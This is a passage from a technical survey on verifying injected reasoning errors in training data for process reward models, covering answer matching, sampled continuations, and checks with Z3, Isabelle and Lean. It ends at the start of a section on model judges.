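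For code, a better rule is to check the findings that don't match the record before deciding their reward. A critic could earn credit for a recorded bug or a new one that it can demonstrate, lose reward for a claim that a check refutes, and gain or lose little when the result is unclear. Checking a finding takes more work than comparing it with a list, but only the unmatched findings need it. These should not all get full credit, because their quality varies between models. In PROBE's samples, the judges confirmed 64% to 73% of the findings from three of the models, compared with 89% to 95% for the others.

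## Checking corrupted reasoning against the final answer

A written solution to a mathematics problem has no tests to run, but the correct final answer is usually known. The easiest way to confirm an injected error is to compare the corrupted solution's final answer with this reference answer and keep the example only if the two differ.

### Comparing the answers

The check has four steps:

1. Start from a solution whose final answer matches the reference.
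2. Have a model corrupt one step and rewrite the later steps so that they follow from it. Without the rewrite, the old answer would still stand at the end and no corruption would pass.
3. Extract the new final answer, usually from a marked place such as a box.
4. Compare it with the reference and keep the solution if they differ.

The comparison must treat equivalent forms of an answer as equal. If the reference is 1/2, then 0.5 and 2/4 are also right, and a program that compared only the text would record a change of notation as an error. Graders such as Math-Verify therefore turn both answers into mathematical expressions and test whether these are equal, so that √8 matches 2√2. Decimals need a tolerance for rounding, but if it is too large, the check will miss small genuine errors. A solution that breaks off before giving an answer should not count as a confirmed error, because it has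 no final answer to compare with the reference.

The reference answer can also be wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found 16 incorrect or physically defective reference answers. When the reference is wrong, an edit that corrects the reasoning can be labelled a corruption because its final answer doesn't match the reference, just as a correct edit can fail a wrong test.

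If the reference answer is correct and the comparison is reliable, a solution with a different final answer must contain an error. Finding the faulty step is much harder. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists and a pair of debating models independently label the same solutions. The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right in 95.6% of cases, but when both named a first wrong step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

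### A wrong step with a right answer

Suppose the problem is to decide whether 7 × 8 is even. The correct solution calculates 56 and answers yes. A model then corrupts the calculation to 54, which is also even. The answer is still yes, so the filter discards the example even though the multiplication is wrong. If the model had written 55, the answer would have changed and the filter would have kept an equally genuine error.

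Ordinary model output can also contain errors and still reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 of the physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained an error. In seven of these, a numerical or algebraic slip didn't affect the requested result. Another eight errors were in abandoned approaches or were corrected later, and seven were in side remarks.

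Only two of the 24 solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One counted how many of a set of values were below 14. It wrongly claimed that two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, were identical, but both were below 14 and the count was right.

An answer check can therefore score well while missing a whole class of errors. On these 237 solutions, it would catch all 83 with wrong answers and raise no false alarms, but it would miss all 24 errors in solutions with right answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on flawed and sound solutions, would still be 88.8%.

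As with bugs that no test exposes, discarding corrupted examples that still reach the correct answer is safer than reusing them as correct work. But the filter then selects for errors that change the answer, so a critic trained on its output sees few errors that don't. How many are lost depends on the question, because many errors leave a yes-or-no answer or a count unchanged, but few leave an exact sum unchanged.

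### A wrong answer with the wrong step on record

The check can also pass an example whose error record points to the wrong place. Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 6 pencils, gives 10 pencils away and shares the rest equally between two classes. A developer asks a model to corrupt step 3, but the model also changes a number in step 2:

| Step | Original | Two errors | One error |
|---|---|---|---|
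| 1 | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| 2 | 72 − 10 = 62 | 72 − 12 = 60 | 72 − 12 = 60 |
| 3 | 62 ÷ 2 = 31 | 60 ÷ 2 = 20 | 60 ÷ 2 = 30 |

Both altered solutions have a wrong final answer, so both pass the check. The record lists step 3 as the first error, so a critic that correctly names step 2 loses reward. The record is even less accurate in the last column, because step 3 there only carries forward an earlier error.

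Comparing the text before the recorded step with the original takes almost no effort and shows whether the model changed any earlier steps. Preventing the model from changing them is safer still. Chen and colleagues do this by giving their error-inserting model the solution so far and having it rewrite only the last step.

The recorded location can still be wrong. The model may make a harmless edit to step 3, then make a real mistake in step 5 while rewriting the rest. The final answer is wrong and the earlier text is unchanged, but the error is still recorded at step 3. One rewritten ending isn't enough to distinguish this from a real error in step 3, but many might be.

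### Sampling many continuations

Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating a probability by repeated random trials, uses this idea to locate an error. A model receives the problem and the solution up to some step, then finishes it several times. The step's score is the share of these continuations that reach the reference answer:

score of step t = (continuations from step t with the right answer) ÷ (all continuations from step t)

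In the pencil example, a model that continues from step 1 should usually get 31. If it continues from the altered step 2 and uses the 60, it gets 30 every time. The score drops from near 1 to 0 at step 2, where the error is.

Usually, a step counts as correct if at least one continuation succeeds, and the first step with a score of 0 is labelled as the first error. Some developers instead train on the score itself, as a "soft" label between 0 and 1. Longer solutions require more continuations, since eight from each of ten steps make 80.

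But the score measures how likely a particular model is to succeed from a step, not whether the step is right. Suppose the model succeeds only 10% of the time after a correct step in a very hard problem, and also 10% of the time after a wrong step in another problem. A step is labelled "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds, so both steps have a 57% chance of that label with eight continuations and a 97% chance with 32. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of the 10% but doesn't help distinguish the two steps.

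*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a statistical model of the sampling to derive that, among steps labelled correct, those with the fewest successful continuations have the least reliable labels. Treating one lucky success in eight continuations the same as eight successes discards this difference in reliability.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how such labels affect a critic trained on them. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once by sampling and once with a model judge, then tested the resulting process reward models on ProcessBench. The benchmark's F1 score combines the share of flawed solutions whose first error the critic finds with the share of correct solutions it accepts. The average F1 was 40.1 with sampled labels, 46.5 with judged labels, and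 56.5 with human labels on about 264,000 solutions.

The gap was widest on correct solutions to olympiad problems. The critic trained on sampled labels accepted only 41.3% of those from OlympiadBench, compared with 97.1% for the one trained on judged labels. This is probably because the sampling model often failed on hard problems even after correct steps, which trained the critic to reject correct solutions. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both methods agreed on the error's location, about 40% remained, and training on them worked about as well as training on all the judged data.

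### How often models recover

Models often recover from an injected mistake, sometimes without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working that reasoning models write before their final answer. In one case, the error led to a conclusion of $20 in the working, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

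Silent recovery was the usual outcome for three models in the DeepSeek-R1 family on GSM8K's grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, they gave the right answer even though their working still ended in a wrong one. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected errors much more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on the harder MATH500. Silent recovery also occurred on unpublished problems and when the researchers hid the question, so memorised answers and a fresh attempt at the question don't fully explain it.

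An answer check would discard all of these examples, although each contains a genuine error. This problem may be worse for injected errors than for natural ones. When the 8-billion-parameter R1 model made an error of its own on GSM8K, its final answer was right only about 11% of the time. Wu, Kapur and colleagues saw the same pattern with arithmetic and Sudoku.

Other models are often misled by the mistake. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher model continued wrong solutions by a smaller student. On problems that the teacher could usually solve, it succeeded 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it continued from near the end of the student's solution. From that point, 35% of its continuations reached the student's wrong answer. When it continued correct solutions, its accuracy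 never fell below 93%. Sampling with this teacher would therefore expose many errors that sampling with Qwen3-4B would label as correct steps.

Chen and colleagues require at least 75% success from the original step and none from the corrupted one. This strict rule guards well against problems that are too hard. If a harmless edit leaves the chance of success at 75%, eight continuations will all fail only about once in 65,000 tries.

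The rule rejects some genuine errors, because a single continuation that recovers the correct answer is enough to rule a step out. Only 21.5% of the corrupted steps passed at first, and 33.6% passed after two rounds of training the model that wrote them. That training treats every step that fails the check as a failed attempt, so it also steers the model away from genuine errors that a solver can repair. A correct but unhelpful step could still pass if every continuation from it fails to reach the correct answer.

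### SCAN: trusting the sampler where it is competent

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often sampling gives the wrong location for an error. They ran eight continuations per step on ProcessBench and compared the results with the experts' labels. The label for the whole solution was wrong in 56.2% of cases with Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Labels came too early when the sampler failed after a correct step, mostly on questions it rarely solved. Labels came too late, or not at all, when the sampler recovered from the real error. For the stronger Qwen model, this happened mostly on questions that were easy for it. Late labels were often only a step or two off.

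SCAN makes three corrections based on these patterns:

- **Selection:** It estimates the model's "self-confidence" on each question, meaning the share of its own complete attempts that get the right answer. It keeps only questions with a high share.
- **Soft labels near the error:** The two steps before the estimated first error receive a score between 0 and 1, because the real error may be there. Earlier steps keep their ordinary labels.
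- **Adjustment for ability:** It divides those scores by the self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1. If 25% of continuations succeed and the model solves 80% of attempts at the question, the label becomes 0.31. This makes scores from weak and strong samplers more comparable.

The share of wrong labels fell to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. These figures come from ProcessBench, used as a stand-in because SCAN's own training data had no human labels. The selection also favours problems the sampler can already solve, so fewer hard ones reach the critic.

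The cleanest test of the corrections compared critics trained on 100,000 examples with and without them. Both versions also used labels from a stronger model, QwQ-32B. With the corrections, the critic's ProcessBench score rose from 52.5 to 60.8. Ding and colleagues also report a much larger rise, from 19.9 to 59.1, but it starts from a model without any critic training, so it reflects the value of training as a whole.

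SCAN doesn't fix the problem in the 7 × 8 example. It accepts solutions with right answers as clean without checking their steps, because checking them all would take too many resources. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that errors in such solutions go undetected. Zheng and colleagues found that these errors are common in solutions to problems from MATH, the dataset SCAN draws its questions from. They should be rarer in solutions to questions that the model usually solves, but the critic is still trained to treat any that remain as correct steps.

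### Discounting repaired steps

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) compared sampled labels with human ones for each step rather than each solution. With seven samplers, the labels matched on only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger models were no better than smaller ones. These figures aren't comparable with SCAN's, because the labels for a ten-step solution can be right on nine steps and still put the first error in the wrong place.

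Their first correction deals with recovery. A judge reads each successful continuation and decides whether it explicitly revises the step under examination. If a continuation corrects 7 × 8 from 54 to 56, its right answer no longer counts in favour of the step that gave 54. Agreement with the human labels rose, but to 71% at most. The method can only detect visible corrections, and Phan and colleagues found that some models mostly recover without stating the correction.

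The second correction deals mainly with correct steps that the sampler failed to build on. Xie and colleagues trained a critic on the labels and had it score every step. Where the score differed from the label by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score, then trained the critic again. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a step labelled 0 that the critic scored at 0.8 got the new label 0.8. They repeated this with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1.

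They trained on the same 128,000 solutions each time. The last column shows how often the critic's favourite among eight attempts by another model had the right answer, averaged over four sets of problems:

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Without repaired continuations | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| With repeated relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

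The gain in finding errors is large, but the one in choosing answers is less useful than it looks, because taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8%.

For example, one solution wrongly treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The critic trained on plain labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final critic scored it 35.8. In another solution, the score for correctly converting a base-3 number to 23 rose from 40.3 with the first critic to 89.1 with the final one.

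Letting the critic relabel the data is risky because its confident mistakes become part of its next training set. Xie and colleagues saw improvement in every round, but they had first removed many false labels. With noisier labels, the critic would more often be wrong when it disagreed with a label.

### Sorting new errors from propagated ones

Even a correct location for the first error leaves the later steps to classify. In October 2026, *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* described a way to sort them. A teacher model lists the steps it considers wrong, and a judge, Qwen3-8B, sees the reference answer and assigns each one to a category:

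- A **new error** would still be wrong if every earlier step were correct.
- A **propagated error** reasons validly from an earlier wrong result.
- A **restatement** repeats an earlier wrong result without new reasoning.
- **Not an error** means that the step is correct.

In the pencil example with one mistake, step 2 is a new error and step 3 is a propagated one. In the version with two mistakes, both steps are new errors because 60 ÷ 2 isn't 20.

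The judge found that 73% to 81% of the flagged steps were real errors, counting the first three categories together. The paper doesn't report these categories separately, so it is unclear how many flags pointed to the source of a mistake. The rate also measures only whether the flags were right, not how many errors the teacher missed.

Still, the teacher's flags were about as accurate where it almost never reached the right answer (73%) as where it nearly always did (74%). A model can therefore recognise an error that it can't recover from. This is a reason to ask a model about a step directly rather than infer the step's correctness from how the model continues.

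The sorting was used only to measure the quality of the flags, and nobody tested its effect on training. The paper's reported gains come from using the critiques to guide rewriting. When a student model's answer is wrong, the teacher lists the errors, and the student keeps its solution up to the last error and writes a new ending using the critique. Compared with the same kind of training without critiques, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.1% to 54.7% for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and from 34.8% to 38.9% for one with 0.6 billion. Giving the larger student only the reference answer, without the critique, lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points.

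A developer of critics could apply the same categories to the step named in each error record. If the judge classifies that step as a propagated error or a restatement, the original error is earlier and the record needs correcting. But the judge shouldn't just look for where the solution departs from the reference answer. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the correct answers, the models flagged a step after the first error in 34.7% of flawed solutions, up from 20.9% without the answers.

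## Checking steps with symbolic solvers and proof assistants

Answer checks test a step indirectly, using the solution's final answer. If the step is written in a formal language, a program can check directly whether it follows from the previous steps.

### What the tools can certify

A solver such as Z3 looks for values that make a set of logical formulas all true. To check a step of reasoning, a developer gives the solver the step's premises and the negation of its conclusion. If no values make all of these true, the premises can't hold without the conclusion, so the step is valid. If Z3 finds such values, they are a counterexample.

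*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem that has three premises: A, "A implies B" and "B implies C". A first step that concludes B from A and "A implies B" passes, because these premises contradict "not B". Suppose the next step concludes C but cites only B and "A implies B". Z3 finds that both cited premises can be true while C is false, so the step is invalid as written, although C follows from the full set of premises.

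Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean cover far more mathematics than Z3, but a person or a model has to supply the proof. The author states a theorem in the assistant's language and writes commands, called tactics in Lean, to prove it. The program then checks every inference. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved, unless the proof contains `sorry`, which both languages use as a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean only gives a warning when a proof contains `sorry`.

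A proof assistant's rejection shows only that this particular proof doesn't work. The statement may still be true, and the fault may be as small as a wrong name for a library theorem. Proof assistants are therefore better at confirming that a step is sound than at confirming that it is wrong.

### Building a step that cannot follow

In May 2026, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* described a way to inject errors into logical reasoning so that the first-error label is correct by construction. A program first builds a correct chain C⁺ with steps s⁺₁ to s⁺_T. Each step has supporting facts, a rule and a conclusion. The state Pₜ contains the initial facts and everything established before step t. Step t is valid if its conclusion follows from Pₜ under the rules.

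The program then picks a step k and builds a corrupted chain C⁻ that meets three conditions:

- **Same prefix:** s⁻ₜ = s⁺ₜ for every t < k.
- **Corrupted step:** The conclusion of s⁻ₖ is not derivable from Pₖ.
- **Recomputed ending:** Every step after k follows from the corrupted conclusion, as if it were true.

For most types of error, a symbolic prover tries to derive the corrupted step's conclusion from the original prefix. If it succeeds, the pipeline rejects the example.

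Suppose it is snowing, and these rules hold:

1. If it is snowing, the school is closed.
2. If the school is closed, Mia is at home.
3. Either Mia is at home or the dog is at the neighbours', but not both.
4. If it is snowing, the buses are not running.

The table shows a correct chain and two attempts to corrupt its second step:

| Step | Correct chain | Rejected corruption | Kept corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
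| 1 | The school is closed | The school is closed | The school is closed |
| 2 | So Mia is at home | So the buses are not running | So Mia is not at home |
| 3 | So the dog is not at the neighbours' | (none) | So the dog is at the neighbours' |

A closed school doesn't stop the buses, so the step in the third column gives a bad reason. But the snow and rule 4 do imply that the buses aren't running. Adding "the buses are running" to the facts and rules produces a contradiction, so the conclusion is derivable and the pipeline rejects the example. In the last column, adding "Mia is at home" produces no contradiction, so the corrupted conclusion is not derivable, and the pipeline keeps it and recomputes step 3.

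Kamoi and colleagues' method would label the bus step as an error, because it checks a conclusion only against the premises that the step cites. In one of their training examples, a step makes the same kind of mistake by citing an irrelevant fact for a conclusion that another fact in the problem supports. Both rules are reasonable, but a developer who mixed data labelled under both would give the critic conflicting labels.

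The derivability test can't confirm structural errors, such as redundant steps and missing prerequisites, because their conclusions may well be derivable. The pipeline instead checks that these steps break a rule about the order or direction of reasoning. Chains with structural errors make up 4,299 of the 20,000 training chains (21.5%), so the guarantee that the conclusion doesn't follow covers the other 78.5%.

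### What critics learned from these chains

The paper used the chains to train process reward models, which chose the best of eight answers on seven reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen-2.5-7B. The best competing critics, trained on other data, reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the advantage over them is small.

One of the comparison figures also can't be right. On a benchmark about the order of events, the most common of Llama's eight answers was reportedly correct for 72.0% of the questions, but at least one of the eight was correct for only 60.4%. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because the most common answer is one of the eight. This casts some doubt on small differences in the same results.

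On the mathematical solutions in ProcessBench, the Llama critic's F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and to 19.2 after 20,000. The training data contained no mathematics, so some of what the critic learned transferred to mathematics. Its best score is still well below the 30.4 that Xie and colleagues obtained with plain sampled labels on mathematical solutions, although they had far more training data.

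### Labelling each step with Z3 and Isabelle

FoVer, a method by Kamoi and colleagues, labels mistakes that models make by themselves, but a developer could use the same checks on injected errors. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write solutions to logic puzzles in formal notation, and Z3 checks each step. For school-level word problems, Qwen turns the problem into an Isabelle theorem and then writes a proof. The resulting dataset has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong.

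Isabelle normally stops at the first error, which would leave the later steps without labels. FoVer therefore runs it once for each step, with `sorry` in place of the proof of every other step. An earlier run with `sorry` for every step removes proofs with invalid notation, such as × instead of *, so these don't enter the dataset as reasoning errors. But a true step can still fail if the model's proof command is too weak to prove it.

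Testing steps separately also means assuming the earlier ones are true, so a propagated error counts as correct if it follows from the earlier mistake. If an earlier step contradicts the problem's premises, any later step may pass the check, because a contradiction implies every statement.

Even a perfect check covers only the formal problem. One of the Isabelle examples, about the ages of Jorge and Simon, assumes that Simon's age in 2010 is his current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005). His current age works out at 57, which would make him more than 2,000 years old in 2010. The dataset labels the step that substitutes 57 into this formula as correct, because it follows from the assumptions. The only step labelled wrong is a later one that simplifies the bracket to 83.

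Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on this data and compared them with the original versions. In most of their tests, the critic chose among seven solutions, and the score is the percentage of correct choices. On ProcessBench, the score is the chance that the critic rates a random correct step above a random wrong one (AUROC), so it isn't comparable with the F1 scores above.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
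|---|---|---|
| Logic in ordinary language | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Non-mathematical exam questions | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |
| Schedules, moving objects and sorting | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |
| ProcessBench (AUROC) | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |

The critics became clearly better at recognising wrong steps in ordinary mathematical prose, though they had trained only on formal solutions. They improved less, and less consistently, at choosing answers. Training also made the Llama critic stricter than a human reader would be. When a solution rounded 245/45 to 5.44, the critic's score for the step fell from 1.00 to 0.68, although the rounding didn't affect the answer.

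### When Lean rejects a sound step

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label proofs written in ordinary language. It gave Claude models about 17,800 theorems and asked for proofs in which every sentence had a matching line of Lean. The models got no feedback from Lean and were not told to make mistakes, so the errors in the October 2026 dataset arose naturally, but they pose the same labelling problem as injected errors.

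The pipeline compiles each proof in Lean, treats the first line that fails as the first error, and labels that step and all later ones "incorrect". A second model call then uses the error message to classify the fault as one in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. This call can try once to repair a syntax error, and the pipeline keeps the repaired proof only if it compiles.

In one example, the task is to prove that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. The proof writes n as d × k and uses the fact that x − y always divides x^m − y^m. With x = 2^d, y = 1 and m = k, this gives the result. Lean rejected the step because the model had cited the library theorem in a form the library didn't accept. The classifier recorded a misapplied theorem, though the sentence in the proof was true and relevant. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*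 (2026) describes a related problem, where a true step can be unusable in Lean because it doesn't fit the current goal.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured the problem with a blind audit. Claude Opus 5 looked for the first error in each of 100 unlabelled proofs and gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. This fits the evidence behind the labels, since a "correct" label rests on a complete formal proof and an "incorrect" one on a failed attempt at one.

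In a second audit, the same model judged 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes. For each step, it received the preceding steps and had to decide whether the flagged step was true and adequately justified.

| Recorded class of the first error | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | 28 of 30 |
| Misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 |
| Other formalisation failure | 26 of 30 |
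| Misused automation | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 |

The researchers then removed every proof whose first error was in one of the top four classes, which was about a third of the incorrect proofs. But the bottom two classes are the largest of those that remain, and the auditor judged 43% of the steps flagged in them to be sound. The researchers say this is mostly because some correct steps failed in Lean for formal reasons, and the classifier mistook those failures for mathematical errors.

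### The auditor can err too

The 43% is a rough estimate of the rate of false error labels. With samples of 30, the true share for either class could be between about 27% and 61%, even if the auditor were always right. The auditor was also a single model from the same company as the models that wrote the proofs, so it may have missed mistakes that those models tend to make.

A proof from the held-out test set shows how hard the question can be. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four whose product is a fourth power. Each of the nine primes up to 25 can appear in a number's factorization an odd or even number of times, which gives 512 possible patterns. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a square.

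Step 5 of the proof removes pairs of numbers with the same pattern until at most 512 numbers are left. The stated conclusion is that a set of n numbers yields at least (n − 512)/2 pairs. Lean rejected the step, and the dataset labels it an unjustified assumption. But the argument seems sound as worded, because any set of more than 512 numbers must include two with the same pattern.

The gap seems to be in step 6, which counts the square roots of the products instead of the pairs. Two pairs can share a root, since 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6², so there can be fewer different roots than pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both marked step 6 as the first error, and the benchmark scored them as wrong. The Lean line for step 5 already refers to a set of roots, so it may have failed because of a claim that isn't in the sentence beside it.

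### Training on LeanPRM

The final dataset has 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on it with reinforcement learning, using this reward for proofs that contain an error:

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of incorrect steps flagged) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

Multiplying the two shares prevents the critic from getting the first part of the reward by giving every step the same label. But if the record wrongly marks a correct proof as incorrect from step 5 onwards, a critic that accepts every step gets a reward of 0, and one that raises a false objection to step 5 and rejects every later step gets 1.

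Training still helped. The table compares the resulting critic with one trained in the same way on PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. The measures differ from row to row.

| Test | Untrained | LeanPRM | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out LeanPRM proofs (every step label right) | 48.2 | 74.7 | 60.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 72.8 | 63.1 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 66.4 | 57.0 |
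| PRMBench (first error) | 42.5 | 47.4 | 43.3 |
| ProcessBench (F1) | 74.3 | 74.9 | 83.0 |

The rise from 48.2 to 74.7 is the least informative result, because the same pipeline labelled both the training data and the held-out data. A critic could improve its score there by learning which valid steps tend to fail in Lean. The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, because their labels come from elsewhere, but they don't show how much Lean contributed. The researchers didn't train a critic on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, so practice with long proofs could explain some of the gains.

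The critic did worse than human labels on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that labelling conventions explain most of the gap. LeanPRM counts an unjustified step as an error even if it is true, whereas ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. In a longer training run, the critic placed 379 flags before the benchmark's first labelled error, up from 158. The increase could reflect a stricter convention or a critic that has learned to reject sound steps, and nobody has inspected the early flags to find out which.

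A proof's wording can also reveal its label, as comments can in code. The researchers removed proofs whose faulty step contained phrases such as "does not follow". Yet one of their incorrect example proofs still describes its faulty step as "the weak point of this attempted construction".

### Faulty proofs written in Lean

If the critic's job is to judge Lean proofs instead of prose, a rejection is enough to confirm an error, because a proof that Lean rejects isn't a valid Lean proof. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, paired correct proofs of competition problems with faulty ones to test how well models tell them apart. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to produce the faulty versions in five ways:

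- **Minimal change:** The model alters one detail of a correct proof, such as swapping two assumptions.
- **Misleading comments:** The model adds confident explanations to a proof that another model had already got wrong.
- **Python code:** The model writes a Python program in place of a Lean proof.
- **Forced mistakes:** The model writes a proof with a typical error, such as using the theorem for 0 + n where the problem needs n + 0.
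- **Verbose proofs:** The model writes a long and elaborate proof that fails.

Every faulty version except the Python programs had to parse as Lean code and then fail Lean's type checker. The Python programs skipped both checks because Python code doesn't parse as Lean. They are wrong only because the task asks for a Lean proof, and may solve the problem correctly. Another filter removed superficial errors such as an unexpected symbol. For each strategy, the researchers sampled 50 pairs and inspected ten by hand.

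The type checker confirms that a proof fails but not that its mathematics is wrong. In the paper's example of a verbose proof, the goal is n + 0 = n. The proof first establishes that n + 0 = 0 + n and 0 + n = n, which together give the result, and according to the accompanying comment, only the final command fails. Labelling this as an error would be correct in training data for a critic of Lean code, but the label would be wrong if somebody translated the proof into prose.

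Strategies also differ in what a critic can learn from them. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to compare answers, picked the right proof in all of the Python pairs but in only 2% of the verbose ones. A critic trained mostly on the easy Python pairs could score well by recognising the programming language. Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall, scoring 59.8% when it had to choose correctly in both orders of presentation, though newer models may do better.

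*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes a larger collection built in a similar way. It starts from proofs that compile, changes a line, several lines, a tactic or a theorem name, and keeps the altered proof only if it no longer compiles. It stores the compiler's message with a plain-language explanation. This gives the critic a concrete reason for each failure, though compilation doesn't always stop where the mistake began.

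### Translation can hide the error

To check errors in an ordinary solution, a developer has to translate the solution into a formal language, and the translation can remove the errors. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this by editing proofs before translation. For example, if a solution derives 2x = 14 from 2x + 3 = 17 and an edit changes the 14 to 16, a faithful translation would contain 2x = 16, which Lean could then reject. The seven models mostly restored the original content instead. When the researchers deleted the justification for a step, they counted a translation as faithful only if it left the gap open.

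In a labelling pipeline, such a repair would make a genuine error look like a corruption that had no effect. The developer would then discard a good example or, worse, label it as correct.

Silent repairs are also a problem for people who want feedback on their own reasoning. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks students' proofs in Lean. If the tool repaired a mistake during translation, the student couldn't tell whether it had checked their original argument. The tool therefore translates its Lean version of each step back into ordinary language for the student to compare with what they wrote. A developer could compare corrupted steps with their back-translations in the same way.

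Lean can't detect a mistranslation by itself. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a translator changes "there are infinitely many odd numbers" to "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are true, so Lean accepts a proof of the wrong theorem. Less obvious changes can make a theorem trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the claim that a function reaches a maximum, meaning that some x satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. Swapping the order of the quantifiers gives "for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is always true because x can be y. A pilot study in the same paper found some change of meaning in 19% of a model's translations of graduate-level statements.

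Model judges can compare a Lean statement with the original step. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a judge give separate scores for whether the two make the same inference, concern the same objects and run in the same direction. It accepts the translation only if the total and every critical score are high enough. But *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) found that how reliable a judge's rejection is depends on the translator. The study reviewed statements that compiled but that model judges had rejected. For six of the seven systems that translated in one attempt, at least 78% of these were real translation errors. For two models, only 4 of 54 were, so the judges were usually wrong.

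The May 2026 construction starts with formulas, so it doesn't have to translate text into them. It injects and checks the error in symbols, then has a model put the chain into words. The wording can create new problems, because the sentences may be related in ways that the symbols are not. In one supposedly correct chain, a person named London maps whale songs for work but has a career that keeps them "firmly on dry land". A critic that questioned this combination would lose reward. The paper reports no check of whether the translated steps keep the intended errors.

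### Better evidence for injected errors

Unlike LeanPRM's natural errors, an injected error has a correct original to compare against. A developer can translate both versions into Lean with the same names and proof commands, and require Lean to accept the original and reject the corrupted version. This applies the exposing-test rule to proofs. A wrong library name is then a less likely cause of the failure, since the same name worked in the original.

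Proving the opposite of the corrupted claim is an even stronger check. For example, from 2x + 3 = 17, Lean can prove that 2x is not 16. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal claim is false, whereas a failed attempt to prove 2x = 16 is only weak evidence of an error. This check doesn't work for steps that are true but unjustified. For those, the developer needs to test what the earlier steps imply, as in the snow example, or judge how much a solution has to spell out.

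Both methods need a formal version of the problem, which limits them mostly to logic, mathematics and parts of programming. Even there, coverage is uneven. The May 2026 construction uses a fixed set of rule templates, and 98% of LeanPRM's theorems come from two existing collections. FoVer leaves out logic problems with temporary assumptions, such as proofs by contradiction. A claim that a medical summary omits an important side effect, or that an essay misrepresents its source, usually has no formal version to check.

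## Checking with model judges and human samples

When no program can test whether an error is real, someone has to read the work and decide. Expert readers are slow and expensive, so developers usually use a model judge and have people check a sample of its decisions.

A program can still help check simple edits. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserts general, mathematical, numerical and citation errors into papers on astrophysics and machine learning, at three levels of severity. It also keeps a clean copy of each paper to measure how often a reviewer raises false alarms. The pipeline keeps an edit only if a mechanical validator accepts it, and otherwise tries again. A program can confirm that a number no longer matches the table it came from, but it usually can't tell whether a changed assumption undermines a paper's main result.

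### A judge that rejected almost nothing

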